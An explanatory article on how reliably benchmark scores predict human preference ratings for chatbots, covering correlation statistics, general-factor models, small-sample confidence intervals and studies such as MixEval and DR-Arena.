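Every one of the 55 human ratings correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some of the 160 tests. With only four models, this was almost inevitable, though Schaeffer and colleagues call it promising. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated rankings match exactly 1 time in 24. About seven of the 160 tests would therefore match any given human ranking by chance, and about seven more would reverse it. If all the rankings were random, about 367 of the 8,800 pairings of a test with a human rating would match perfectly. About 1,467 pairings, or one in six, would have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more, which allows two adjacent models to swap places.

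Model size probably explains why most pairs agreed, and luck does not. Larger Llama 2 models do better on most tests, and people mostly prefer their answers, so test scores and preference both rank the models by size. The electricity needed for each answer would also rank them by size, and it would correlate with preference just as well. The study gives good evidence that test scores and preference both rise as Llama 2 grows, but it can't show whether the same tests would identify the better of two equally large models, or of two models from different companies. Having 8,800 correlations doesn't help, because they all come from the same four chatbots.

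Findings about individual tests are even less certain. For instance, chemistry questions from China's university entrance exam fell into the same small group as the harmlessness ratings, separate from nearly all the other tests. Adding one more model to the analysis could easily make such a link disappear.

The team also looked for patterns in the full table of correlations with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. They found three patterns, which they interpreted as three underlying dimensions of performance. With four models, they could not have found more than three. Pearson correlation uses each model's distance from the average, and these distances always add up to zero. If three models are 10 points below, 4 below and 3 above the average, the fourth has to be 11 above it. Only three of the four distances can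 therefore vary freely, so the correlations can have at most three independent patterns. The same holds for Spearman correlation, which uses distances between ranks. The paper gives the maximum as four, so the team presents a limit set by arithmetic as a discovery. One pattern was much stronger than the others, which is more informative because arithmetic does not require it, although a family of models ordered by size would be likely to produce it.

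### Predicting the fourth model from the other three

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the human ratings. For each type of question they used a linear formula:

predicted rating = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₆₀ × score₁₆₀

They chose the weights w using three of the chatbots, then predicted the rating of the fourth. They did this four times, leaving out a different chatbot each time, a procedure called leave-one-out cross-validation. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

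With 160 weights and only three chatbots to fit, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the three known ratings exactly, and most would be useless for predicting the rating of a new one. The usual remedy is to choose the set with the smallest weights, which spreads the prediction over many tests instead of relying heavily on a few.

The family's regularity makes the task easier still. If the 34-billion model scores exactly halfway between the 13-billion and 70-billion models on every test, any weights that fit those two models will predict a rating halfway between theirs. That prediction will be good if people's preferences also rise steadily with size. A formula whose only input was the number of parameters would give nearly the same answer, because 34 billion is slightly more than halfway from 13 to 70 billion on a logarithmic scale. The 160 test scores would therefore have to predict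 ratings better than size alone to be shown useful. Leaving out the smallest or largest model is a harder test, since the formula must extrapolate beyond the range of the data it was fitted to, but a formula based on size alone could do that too.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into the predictions, because they had few models and assumed a linear relationship. They also decline to draw strong conclusions from the weights about which tests matter most.

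### How a general factor produces a correlation

Scores on seemingly unrelated tests also correlate across much larger collections of models. The usual explanation is a general factor, meaning that some models are better at most things, including the things that win votes. Psychologists have discussed the idea since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

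The size of the resulting correlation follows from a short calculation. Put the test scores and the preference ratings on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and do the same for the general factor, G. Then split each into a part that depends on G and a remainder:

test score = a × G + u

preference rating = b × G + v

The weights a and b measure how strongly the test and the votes depend on the general factor. The remainder u might contain knowledge of nutrition, and v a pleasant tone. On this scale, the correlation between test and preference is the average of their product across models. Multiplying out gives ab × G², plus three terms that contain u, v or both. If the remainders are unrelated to G and to each other, those three terms average zero. The average of G² is 1, so

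correlation = ab

A test that looks less relevant to conversation can be the better predictor of preference. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a nutrition test would have a correlation of 0.72 with preference, although it measures nothing about conversation. With a = 0.5 and the same b, a test of polite conversation would have a correlation of only 0.40 if politeness itself did not affect the votes.

If politeness does affect the votes, the two remainders are related and the formula needs another term. Let c be the weight of politeness in the test and d its weight in the votes, with politeness measured separately from G. The correlation is then ab + cd. If c = 0.6 and d = 0.4, the new term adds 0.24, which raises the politeness test's correlation to 0.64. The added 0.24 comes from the test's resemblance to what people vote on, whereas none of the nutrition test's correlation comes from such a resemblance.

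### How closely tests agree with each other

If this account is right, tests on different subjects should also correlate with each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common and calculated the Spearman correlation for each pair. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. The median correlation was therefore high even between categories, and only about 0.11 higher within them.

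Epoch AI points out that release dates affect these figures. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so their order is more likely to differ between tests.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result in a larger sample. It analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a weight of more than 0.76 on that factor, so the factor alone would give any two benchmarks a correlation of at least 0.58 (0.76 × 0.76), and typically about 0.75.

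Human votes seem to depend on the general factor somewhat less than these tests do. *SimBench* (2025) measures how well models simulate human behaviour, which most people don't need from a chatbot. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.71 with Chatbot Arena ratings. If SimBench and MMLU-Pro share only the general factor and depend on it equally, each has a weight of 0.97, because 0.97 × 0.97 is about 0.94. The weight for Arena ratings is then 0.71/0.97, or 0.73. This rough estimate, from a limited set of models, implies that the general factor explains only about half the variation in votes (0.73²). The rest would have to come from qualities that SimBench does not capture, or from noise.

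Other analyses find more than one factor. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and described the results with eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They wanted enough factors to cover 85% of the variation, and their method treats skills as uncorrelated, which tends to split a general factor among several specific ones. The eight factors are therefore compatible with a strong general one. Two models with nearly equal Chatbot Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, had very different skill profiles, a difference that a single number leaves out.

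A statistical factor does not have to be a single ability inside the models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the observation that scores rise together from the claim that one thing causes them to. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson long ago proposed an alternative, that each test draws on many small processes and any two tests share some of them. Chatbots also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers try to make each new model better than the last at everything. Any of these could produce the correlations, and the formula ab holds in each case. But if the scores are correlated because developers have so far improved everything together, the correlations could weaken once developers specialise.

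Krakauer found some signs that scores on different tests have become less closely related. On four tests, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

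### Ability or model size

The general factor could also reflect little more than model size, as it may for Llama 2. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One such task is following a chain of statements about who is lying. The Spearman correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64.

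To remove the effect of size, Kearns first predicted each score from the number of parameters, n:

predicted score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

In this formula, c is the score that guessing would give, β sets how large a model must be to do well, and α sets how steeply scores rise with size. For a task with five options, c is 0.2. When log n equals β, the predicted score is 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 0.6. If a model of that size scores 0.7, it is 0.1 above the prediction. Kearns then correlated these differences instead of the scores.

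Accounting for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which left three quarters of it. Models that are unusually good for their size on one task therefore tend to be unusually good on others. This may be partly because they had more or better training data, which the number of parameters doesn't capture. Many models on the leaderboard are also adapted from the same original model and would share its strengths.

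Kearns argues that earlier studies mistook model size for ability. In one of them, the factor that explained the most variation had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. When Kearns instead let size influence several abilities separately, the dominant factor disappeared. This hardly matters for predicting votes across models of very different sizes, since size and ability would both help. But when someone is choosing between models of the same size, the part of the correlation between test scores and votes that comes from size no longer helps.

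Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, took a different approach and asked how many independent signals a set of scores contains. They first break the scores into uncorrelated components and find the share of the variation, p, that each component explains. Then

effective dimensionality = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The formula gives 6 if six components explain equal shares of the variation, and 1 if a single component explains all of it. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which reports six scores per model, the largest component explains 75.6% of the variation. If the other five split the rest equally, at 4.9% each, the formula would give about 1.7. The actual result is also about 1.7, so the six scores carry slightly less information than two independent scores would.

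The most redundant pair was BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. The least redundant test was IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, such as using a required format. Removing it made the largest difference, 0.30. If voters care about whether a model follows instructions, a developer who wants to predict preference might therefore predict it better by adding an instruction test to a knowledge test than by adding a second knowledge test.

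Sha and Zhao caution that their measure depends on the group of models as much as on the tests. Two tests may require different abilities even if current models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. In one group of 188 well-known models, scores on mathematics problems and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlated at −0.64. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes, although adjusting for size within the smaller group left the correlation almost unchanged at −0.63. A mathematics score could therefore predict preference in one set of models and fail in another. Among the ten models in *RSI Arena* (2026), for instance, scores on a graduate-level science test tracked human ratings, but competition mathematics scores did not.

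The general factor may also be weaker among the best models. When Sha and Zhao ranked the models by average score and examined 500 at a time, the effective dimensionality was 1.4 in the upper middle of the ranking but 2.5 at the top. They suspect that some leading developers concentrate on reasoning and others on following instructions. If so, a test unrelated to conversation will be least reliable for comparing the models that most people choose between.

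### Selecting questions that resemble real ones

A developer can try to raise the correlation by making the test more like what people ask, instead of relying on the general factor alone. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this in *MixEval* while keeping an answer key. They trained a language model to find questions that people had written on the web, then used another model to filter the roughly two million it collected. A program turned each remaining question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used that list to find the most similar question in a pool of 18 existing benchmarks. The resulting test has 4,000 questions, whose topics follow what people ask online. Trivia questions make up 31% of it and MMLU questions 21%.

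Ni and colleagues also selected 1,000 harder questions while keeping the mix of topics similar. They counted a question as hard if many models got it wrong, and gave more weight to the mistakes of models that did well overall. A language model checks each answer against the key and grades only whether it is correct.

The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.93 for the full test and 0.96 for the harder one, higher than for any other benchmark in the comparison. The full test costs about 6% as much to run as MMLU. The team estimated that rating one model on Arena would cost about $2,900 at five cents per vote.

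Ni and colleagues credit the realistic mix of questions for much of this, but their results for single benchmarks show that realistic questions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high correlation with Arena. GSM8K, made up entirely of arithmetic word problems, had a correlation of 0.78. BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions come from real Google searches, had a correlation of only 0.37. A model can get half of BoolQ right by guessing, and if most models find the rest easy, the scores do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. In terms of the formula, BoolQ would have a small a. Arena-Hard's designers similarly found that randomly chosen questions from real users predicted votes much less well than difficult ones.

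Breadth is another possible explanation. Of 13 benchmarks that Ni and colleagues classed as general, ten had a correlation above 0.5 with Arena, compared with one of eight specialised benchmarks. A broad test can predict preference better even if none of its questions resembles a conversation, because averaging cancels the remainders. Suppose that ten tests each have a weight of 0.7 on the general factor and that their remainders are unrelated. The weight of their average is

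0.7 / √(0.7² + (1 − 0.7²)/10) = 0.95

If votes have a weight of 0.9, a single test correlates with them at 0.63, and the average of all ten tests correlates with them at 0.86.

To check whether breadth was enough, Ni and colleagues built two comparison tests from the same pool. One drew the same number of questions at random from every benchmark. The other drew questions at random but kept each benchmark's share the same as in MixEval. Both correlated clearly less with Arena than MixEval did, so it mattered which questions the matching procedure chose.

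The selected questions from individual benchmarks also predicted votes better than the full benchmarks did. Selection makes a benchmark narrower, so breadth can't be the reason. This evidence is weaker, though, because the full-benchmark scores appear to come from public leaderboards that covered different models.

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the questions chosen by matching could differ in more than their resemblance to what people ask online. They could also differ in difficulty or in how much they ask for in few words. Difficulty probably accounts for some of the rise from 0.93 to 0.96, since the harder test was not designed to be any closer to what people ask. Isolating the effect of resemblance would require a third comparison test with questions that are just as hard and come from the same benchmarks, but are unlike anything people ask online. If that test also reached about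 0.93, the general factor would be enough to explain MixEval's success.

Without that experiment, we can only roughly separate the contributions of the general factor and resemblance. GSM8K's correlation of 0.78 suggests that a test with almost no resemblance to ordinary questions can achieve most of the harder test's 0.96. Breadth, difficulty and resemblance together would then account for the remaining 0.18. This assumes that the two correlations are comparable, although they come from different sets of models. In the first study of Llama 2, resemblance was also a poor guide to which tests worked. So the general factor probably contributes much more than resemblance when the models differ widely in strength, as they did here, with Arena scores ranging from 927 to 1287.

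Ni and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The base models' MixEval scores correlated at 0.95 with those of the finished chatbots. The team suggests that preference might be predictable before a model can hold a proper conversation, and that the abilities acquired in early training may matter more to people than the later refinements. But both sets of scores come from MixEval, so the correlation shows only that chatbot training barely changes the order of models on a fixed-answer test. People might still care a great deal about the other changes it makes.

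In the MixEval results, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-Turbo both scored 79.7% on the full test and were only 0.2 points apart on the harder one. But on Chatbot Arena, Claude 3 Haiku had 1178 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1102, which means people would choose Claude 3 Haiku in about 61% of direct comparisons.

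## How far can a single correlation figure be trusted?

A correlation summarises a whole set of models, so scores that correlate highly with human preference can still misjudge individual pairs, as MixEval does when it scores Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-Turbo almost equally. The figure also depends on the number of models compared, how much they differ, the random error in the scores and votes, and which of several possible comparisons the researchers reported.

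### Few models

A correlation from ten models is an estimate of the correlation among all models of that kind, and another ten would give a different figure. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to calculate how different it might be. His method first stretches the scale on which the correlation, r, is measured:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A correlation can't exceed 1, so estimates of a correlation near 1 can be too low by much more than they can be too high. After Fisher's z transformation, the errors are roughly symmetrical, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models.

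For r = 0.90, Fisher's z is 1.47. With ten models, the standard error of z is 0.38, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 0.73 to 2.21. These limits correspond to correlations of 0.62 and 0.98. With four models, the standard error is 1, and the interval is wide enough to include moderately negative correlations.

| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.90 |
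|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

These intervals are for Pearson correlations. For correlations less sensitive to outliers, such as rank correlations, *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* multiplies the variance on the z scale by 1 + 0.5r². With ten models and a correlation of 0.90, this lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.62 to 0.53. Fisher's simpler formula therefore gives intervals that are slightly too narrow for most of the correlations benchmark designers publish.

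Confidence intervals make many of these correlations look less precise. Across 20 models, Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation with the ordinary human ranking is 0.932, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.97. MT-Bench's is 0.899, with an interval of 0.76 to 0.96. Because both figures come from the same models, a direct comparison would be more precise than the overlap between the intervals suggests, but the two correlations alone give little reason to prefer Arena-Hard. A better reason is that it separates far more pairs of models.

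Low correlations are just as uncertain. *RSI Arena* compared ten models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. Scores on the AIME mathematics competition correlated with human ratings at only 0.10, but the interval runs from −0.57 to 0.69, so a fairly strong relation remains possible. A more modest figure from a larger sample can be more informative. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combined many benchmarks into one index of capability, which correlated with human preference rankings at 0.70 across 69 models, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.80.

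Researchers differ in how much they conclude from small samples. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own certainty, found a correlation of 0.643 with MMLU across eight models. The confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93, so the paper did not claim that its overall score agrees with other tests. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user. Its two failure rates had correlations of about −0.90 and −0.88 with human ratings, also across eight models, and the paper concluded that they could replace human judgement when ranking models. Fisher's formula gives a confidence interval of −0.98 to −0.52 for the first of these correlations. The human ratings were also rough, since they came from 150 judgements by six people.

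A correlation with a wide interval can still rule out some values. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition between AI agents for industrial maintenance, in which the organisers ranked entries on a public test and again on a hidden one. In one part of the competition, the two rankings of 13 entries had a correlation of −0.13, with an interval of −0.64 to 0.45. This interval is too wide to tell whether the public ranking was slightly useful or useless, and Patel and colleagues call the result only suggestive. But it excludes 0.85, the correlation at which they would accept that rankings carry over to new tasks.

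### Models from the same family

Fisher's formula assumes that the cases are independent (*Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*). Models often aren't, because developers build several from the same data or adapt several from the same original model. Biologists have a similar problem when they compare related species, which inherit many traits from common ancestors. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that n related species usually provide less information than n independent cases, and at the extreme only as much as one.

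Suppose a developer trains all five of its chatbots to use a warm tone that people like. All five then win more votes than their test scores predict. A researcher who counts them as five cases has observed the effect of one decision five times. If the other five models in the study come from a developer that prefers a dry tone, the study's ten models cover only two tones.

Related models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or a base architecture. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their patterns of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. *PhyloLM* (2024) predicted about 48% of the variation in models'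 benchmark scores solely from estimates of how closely the models were related.

For an average over n models whose errors correlate at ρ, there is a simple formula for the effective number of independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether programs involved cryptography. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five models were equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.52) ≈ 1.6 independent judges.

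That formula doesn't apply directly to a correlation between test scores and votes. An error shared by all the models would raise or lower their scores together and leave their order unchanged. Errors that are shared within families but differ between them make the correlation less reliable. In the worst case, the members of each family are nearly copies, and ten models from four families provide about as much information as four models. The interval for a correlation of 0.90 would then be −0.45 to 0.998 instead of 0.62 to 0.98. Real families fall between near copies and independent models. The Llama 2 study is especially vulnerable to this problem because its four models all come from one family.

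Counting families isn't always straightforward either. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well 15 benchmarks agreed with one another. They used 11 models from what they describe as four separate lines of development. Two of the four are generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a third consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Nine of the 11 models are therefore Qwen models or derived from them.

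### Models of similar strength

A correlation can mislead someone choosing between two good models, even if it was calculated from hundreds of independent models. Correlations fall when the models being compared are similar. This effect is called range restriction, and the general factor helps explain it.

Suppose that a test score and a preference rating each have a weight of 0.95 on the general factor, and that the rest of each is unrelated to anything else. Across all models, the factor has a variance of 1. It contributes 0.95², or 0.9025, to the variance of each measure, and the remainder contributes 0.0975. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total:

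0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.0975) = 0.90

Now take only models of similar strength, among which the standard deviation of the general factor is a third as large. Its variance falls to a ninth, so the shared part falls to 0.9025/9, or 0.1003. The remainders stay the same, because good models can still differ in tone or in their knowledge of nutrition. The correlation is now

0.1003 / (0.1003 + 0.0975) = 0.51

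The test is as good as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. If all the quantities are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.90 means that the test and the voters put about 86% of model pairs in the same order. With a correlation of 0.51, they agree on about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 0.51 correlation applies to someone choosing between two leading models, although the benchmark's designers probably published the 0.90.

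Range restriction is an old problem in university admissions, where researchers can follow only the applicants who got in. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among admitted students. The examination's main purpose was to keep weaker applicants out. Researchers therefore often adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. The American *Standards for educational and psychological testing* include this correction, according to *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*. But a company choosing between two leading chatbots has already excluded the weak models, so the lower, uncorrected correlation is the relevant one.

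The fall also occurs in real data. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* calculated Kendall correlations using only pairs of models whose Chatbot Arena ratings were within a chosen distance of each other. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's questions, the correlation was about 0.25 lower for pairs around 40 points apart, a gap at which people prefer the higher-rated model 56% of the time. The analysis left out pairs whose human ratings had overlapping margins of error, so uncertainty about which model people preferred is unlikely to explain the fall.

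Removing weak models doesn't always lower the correlation. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) is an automatic method for evaluating reports that AI systems write from retrieved documents. When its developers kept only the entry each team had marked as its highest priority, 12 in total, the full method's agreement with the reference ranking hardly changed, and agreement improved for simpler versions. The developers suggest that teams had entered several nearly identical systems, which the simpler versions couldn't tell apart. Keeping one entry per team removed many of these near-copies and may not have narrowed the range of quality much.

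### Random error in scores and votes

Random error also lowers a correlation. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models, as opposed to luck in the choice of questions or voters. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula for its effect, which Charles Spearman derived:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of ratings)

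If the true correlation is 0.95 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, the observed correlation is 0.95 × √0.72, or about 0.81. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.85. Carefully designed examinations for people have similar limits. In *Cross-comparison of MRCGP & MRCP(UK) in a database linkage study*, a written examination for British doctors had a reliability of about 0.91, and an assessment of clinical skills had one of about 0.75. Even if both measured the same ability, their correlation could not be expected to exceed 0.83.

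Random error and range restriction make each other worse, because reliability depends on which models are compared. A margin of error of 5 points on a human rating, typical of a leading model on Arena, corresponds to a standard error of about 2.6 points and an error variance of 6.5. Across a wide field of models whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, this error is negligible and reliability is above 0.999. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability falls to 25/(25 + 6.5), or 0.79. A test with a reliability of 0.90 could then correlate with the ratings at about 0.84 at most, however well it measured what people like.

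A low correlation among the best models may therefore mean that the test is poor, that the votes are too few, or both. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this estimate is unstable in small samples. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports simulated experiments in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Collecting more votes and using more questions is safer than relying on this correction.

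The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If an AI judge and the voters both favor confident but false answers, this shared error raises the correlation.

### Choice of reference, models and coefficient

Researchers also have to decide what to compare a new benchmark with, which models to include and how to measure agreement. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of these decisions using published results from more than 40 benchmarks.

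The correlation depended heavily on which benchmark served as the reference. Across 20 models chosen at random, AlpacaEval had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both are meant to assess conversation. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a correlation of 0.81 with MMLU and 0.36 with Chatbot Arena. A designer who wanted to show that a new test agreed with an established one could often choose a reference that gave a high correlation.

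The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Perlitz and colleagues found that the Kendall correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. When they drew small sets of models at random, the standard deviation of the correlations approached 0.25. Agreement was lower when the models were neighbours in the ranking than when they were selected at random, especially in small sets. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

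Pearson correlations were higher than Kendall correlations for the same data, by about 0.2 according to Perlitz and colleagues. The line they fitted to the results implies a smaller difference at the levels of agreement that benchmark designers usually report:

Pearson = 0.86 × Kendall + 0.21

One conversion gives a Pearson correlation of 0.73 for a Kendall correlation of 0.60. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 is therefore easier to pass with one coefficient than with the other, yet at least one earlier study used 0.8 for both.

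Perlitz and colleagues recommend four changes:

- Combine several suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging each model's win rates.
- Use at least ten models, preferably more, chosen at random from the whole range of sizes and types.
- Judge a correlation against those that other benchmarks achieve with the same reference. If these average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a new benchmark with 0.62 counts as agreeing, because it is less than one standard deviation below the average, and one with 0.55 does not.
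- Report agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, so that readers can see whether it holds for close comparisons.

The standard deviation of the results across different choices was 0.31 without these rules. Combining references reduced it to 0.23, better selection of models to 0.20, and the first three rules together to 0.10. The rules make results more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. A combined reference helps show whether a test measures general quality. Someone who wants to predict human votes should instead compare the test with human votes, because mixing in other benchmarks could make the agreement steadier while changing what the test is supposed to predict.

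The paper's 2025 version, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, makes the same case, and researchers have begun to follow its advice. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites the minimum of ten models and uses 15, from a small Llama model to GPT-5.6-Sol. With 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation is still about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so an observed correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance. The paper therefore says only that its sample can distinguish strong agreement from little or none. Ten models is a low minimum for distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.9.

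### Reporting only the best result

A team that develops an automated score usually tries several judges, sets of questions and scoring rules. If it reports only the version that agrees best with people, the published correlation will tend to be too high, because some of that agreement is likely due to chance.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* shows how much choice such a team has. Its main results cover 96 combinations of judge, questions, form of judgement and scoring rule, all tested on the same 18 models. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena ranged from 0.15 to 0.96. Most of this range reflects real differences, since the lowest figures came from weak judges whose grades barely distinguished the models. But even with GPT-4o as the judge and Arena-Hard's questions, the 12 combinations of judgement form and scoring rule ranged from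 0.85 to 0.96, with a median of 0.94. The paper reports all 96 figures, but if a company published only its best one, readers couldn't know about the other 95.

Fisher's formula gives a rough estimate of how much luck can raise the best result. Suppose a team tests five designs on ten models, and each design has a true correlation of 0.80. If the errors in the five results were independent, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.91. With ten designs, it would be about 0.93. The actual inflation would be smaller, because the team would probably test every design on the same models and against the same votes, so the errors would tend to go in the same direction. A team can avoid the problem by choosing its design on one set of models and reporting the correlation for another, provided that the models in the second set aren't closely related to those in the first.

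Several of these weaknesses appear in *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated contest between chatbots that search the web and write research reports. An AI judge builds questions from linked web pages, compares two reports against a checklist of facts, and asks harder follow-up questions until one chatbot clearly wins. Its ranking of six chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from Search Arena, where people vote on answers from chatbots with web search. Gao and colleagues therefore call their system a reliable alternative to human judgement.

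The agreement is unlikely to be pure luck, because only six of the 720 possible rankings of six models give a correlation of 0.94 or more. Its strength is uncertain, though, as Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.99. The Pearson correlation was only 0.74, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.97. It was lower partly because people rated o3-Search and Grok-4-Search one point apart, while DR-Arena put them 83 points apart.

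The human ranking was also a weak reference. One chatbot led with 1201 points, but the other five were within 17 points of each other (1125 to 1142), so people would prefer the highest-rated of these five to the lowest about 52% of the time. DR-Arena reversed the order of one adjacent pair, Claude and Perplexity. Gao and colleagues suggest that voters may have favoured Claude for its better writing and overlooked invented numbers. That may be true, but the voters had put the two only five points apart, so random error could explain the reversal just as well.

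Comparisons with other benchmarks are even less certain. Gao and colleagues report correlations for six rivals, but four of these correlations are based on only four models each. With four models and no ties, Spearman correlations can only take values 0.2 apart, so the difference between one rival's 0.40 and another's 0.20 is the smallest possible. A third rival had a correlation of −0.90 with Search Arena across six models, which, taken at face value, would mean that people prefer chatbots that are worse at research.

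Gao and colleagues also tested simpler versions of DR-Arena. The Spearman correlation fell to 0.83 without the checklist and to 0.77 with only the first round of questions. Using only the second round gave 0.94, the same as the full system. They present these results as evidence that each part of the design helps. With only six models, however, swapping Grok and Perplexity, which are neighbours in DR-Arena's ranking, would be enough to lower the correlation from 0.94 to 0.83, so the fall is weak evidence for the checklist.

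The best evidence for the judge is separate from the correlation across six models. Two experts checked 30 randomly chosen matches, comprising 64 rounds, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.91 between the judge and the experts and 0.88 between the two experts. This supports the judge's individual decisions, but it measures agreement with two experts, not with the people who vote on Search Arena.

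## If a model's score rises, will people like it more?

All the correlations so far compare different models, so they show whether people tend to prefer models with higher scores. A developer working on a single model needs to know whether people will prefer a new version if a change raises its score. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and more practice at reading, but giving a child bigger shoes doesn't improve their reading. Similarly, a benchmark could predict which models people prefer even if raising a model's score doesn't make people like it more.

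### Where the extra points come from

In the general-factor model, general capability, G, affects both the test score and the preference rating. The remainder u affects only the score, and the remainder v affects only the rating. The earlier nutrition test, with weights a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, had a correlation of 0.72 with preference across models. Suppose a developer raises a model's score on this test by 0.9 standard deviations. If better training data made the model more capable in general, G has risen by 1 standard deviation, and the preference rating rises by 0.8. If the developer drilled the model on the test's question format, only u has risen, and the preference rating doesn't change. A forecast based on the correlation would be a rise of 0.65 standard deviations (0.72 × 0.9) in both cases.

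Preference can also rise through v while the score stays the same, for instance when a developer gives the model a friendlier tone, which the test doesn't measure.

After a short round of training, specific changes can easily outweigh general ones. Suppose that across many retrained models, changes in G have a standard deviation of 0.1, while changes in u and v each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated to anything else. The changes in test score then have a variance of 0.81 × 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.098, and the changes in preference have a variance of 0.096. Their covariance is 0.72 × 0.01, or 0.0072, so their correlation is 0.0072 / √(0.098 × 0.096), or 0.07. A test that correlates with preference at 0.72 across models would be almost useless for telling which retrained models people now like better. If the changes in G had a standard deviation of 1, as they might between generations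 of models, the correlation between changes would be 0.89.

### Ten chatbots from one base model

*RSI Arena*, an experiment from October 2026, allows both comparisons. Ten leading AI models each trained a chatbot from the same Nvidia base model. They worked as agents, choosing the data and writing and running the training code themselves. Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 hours of processor time. Its instructions named no benchmark, but said that the chatbot would be evaluated both by people and on unseen data.

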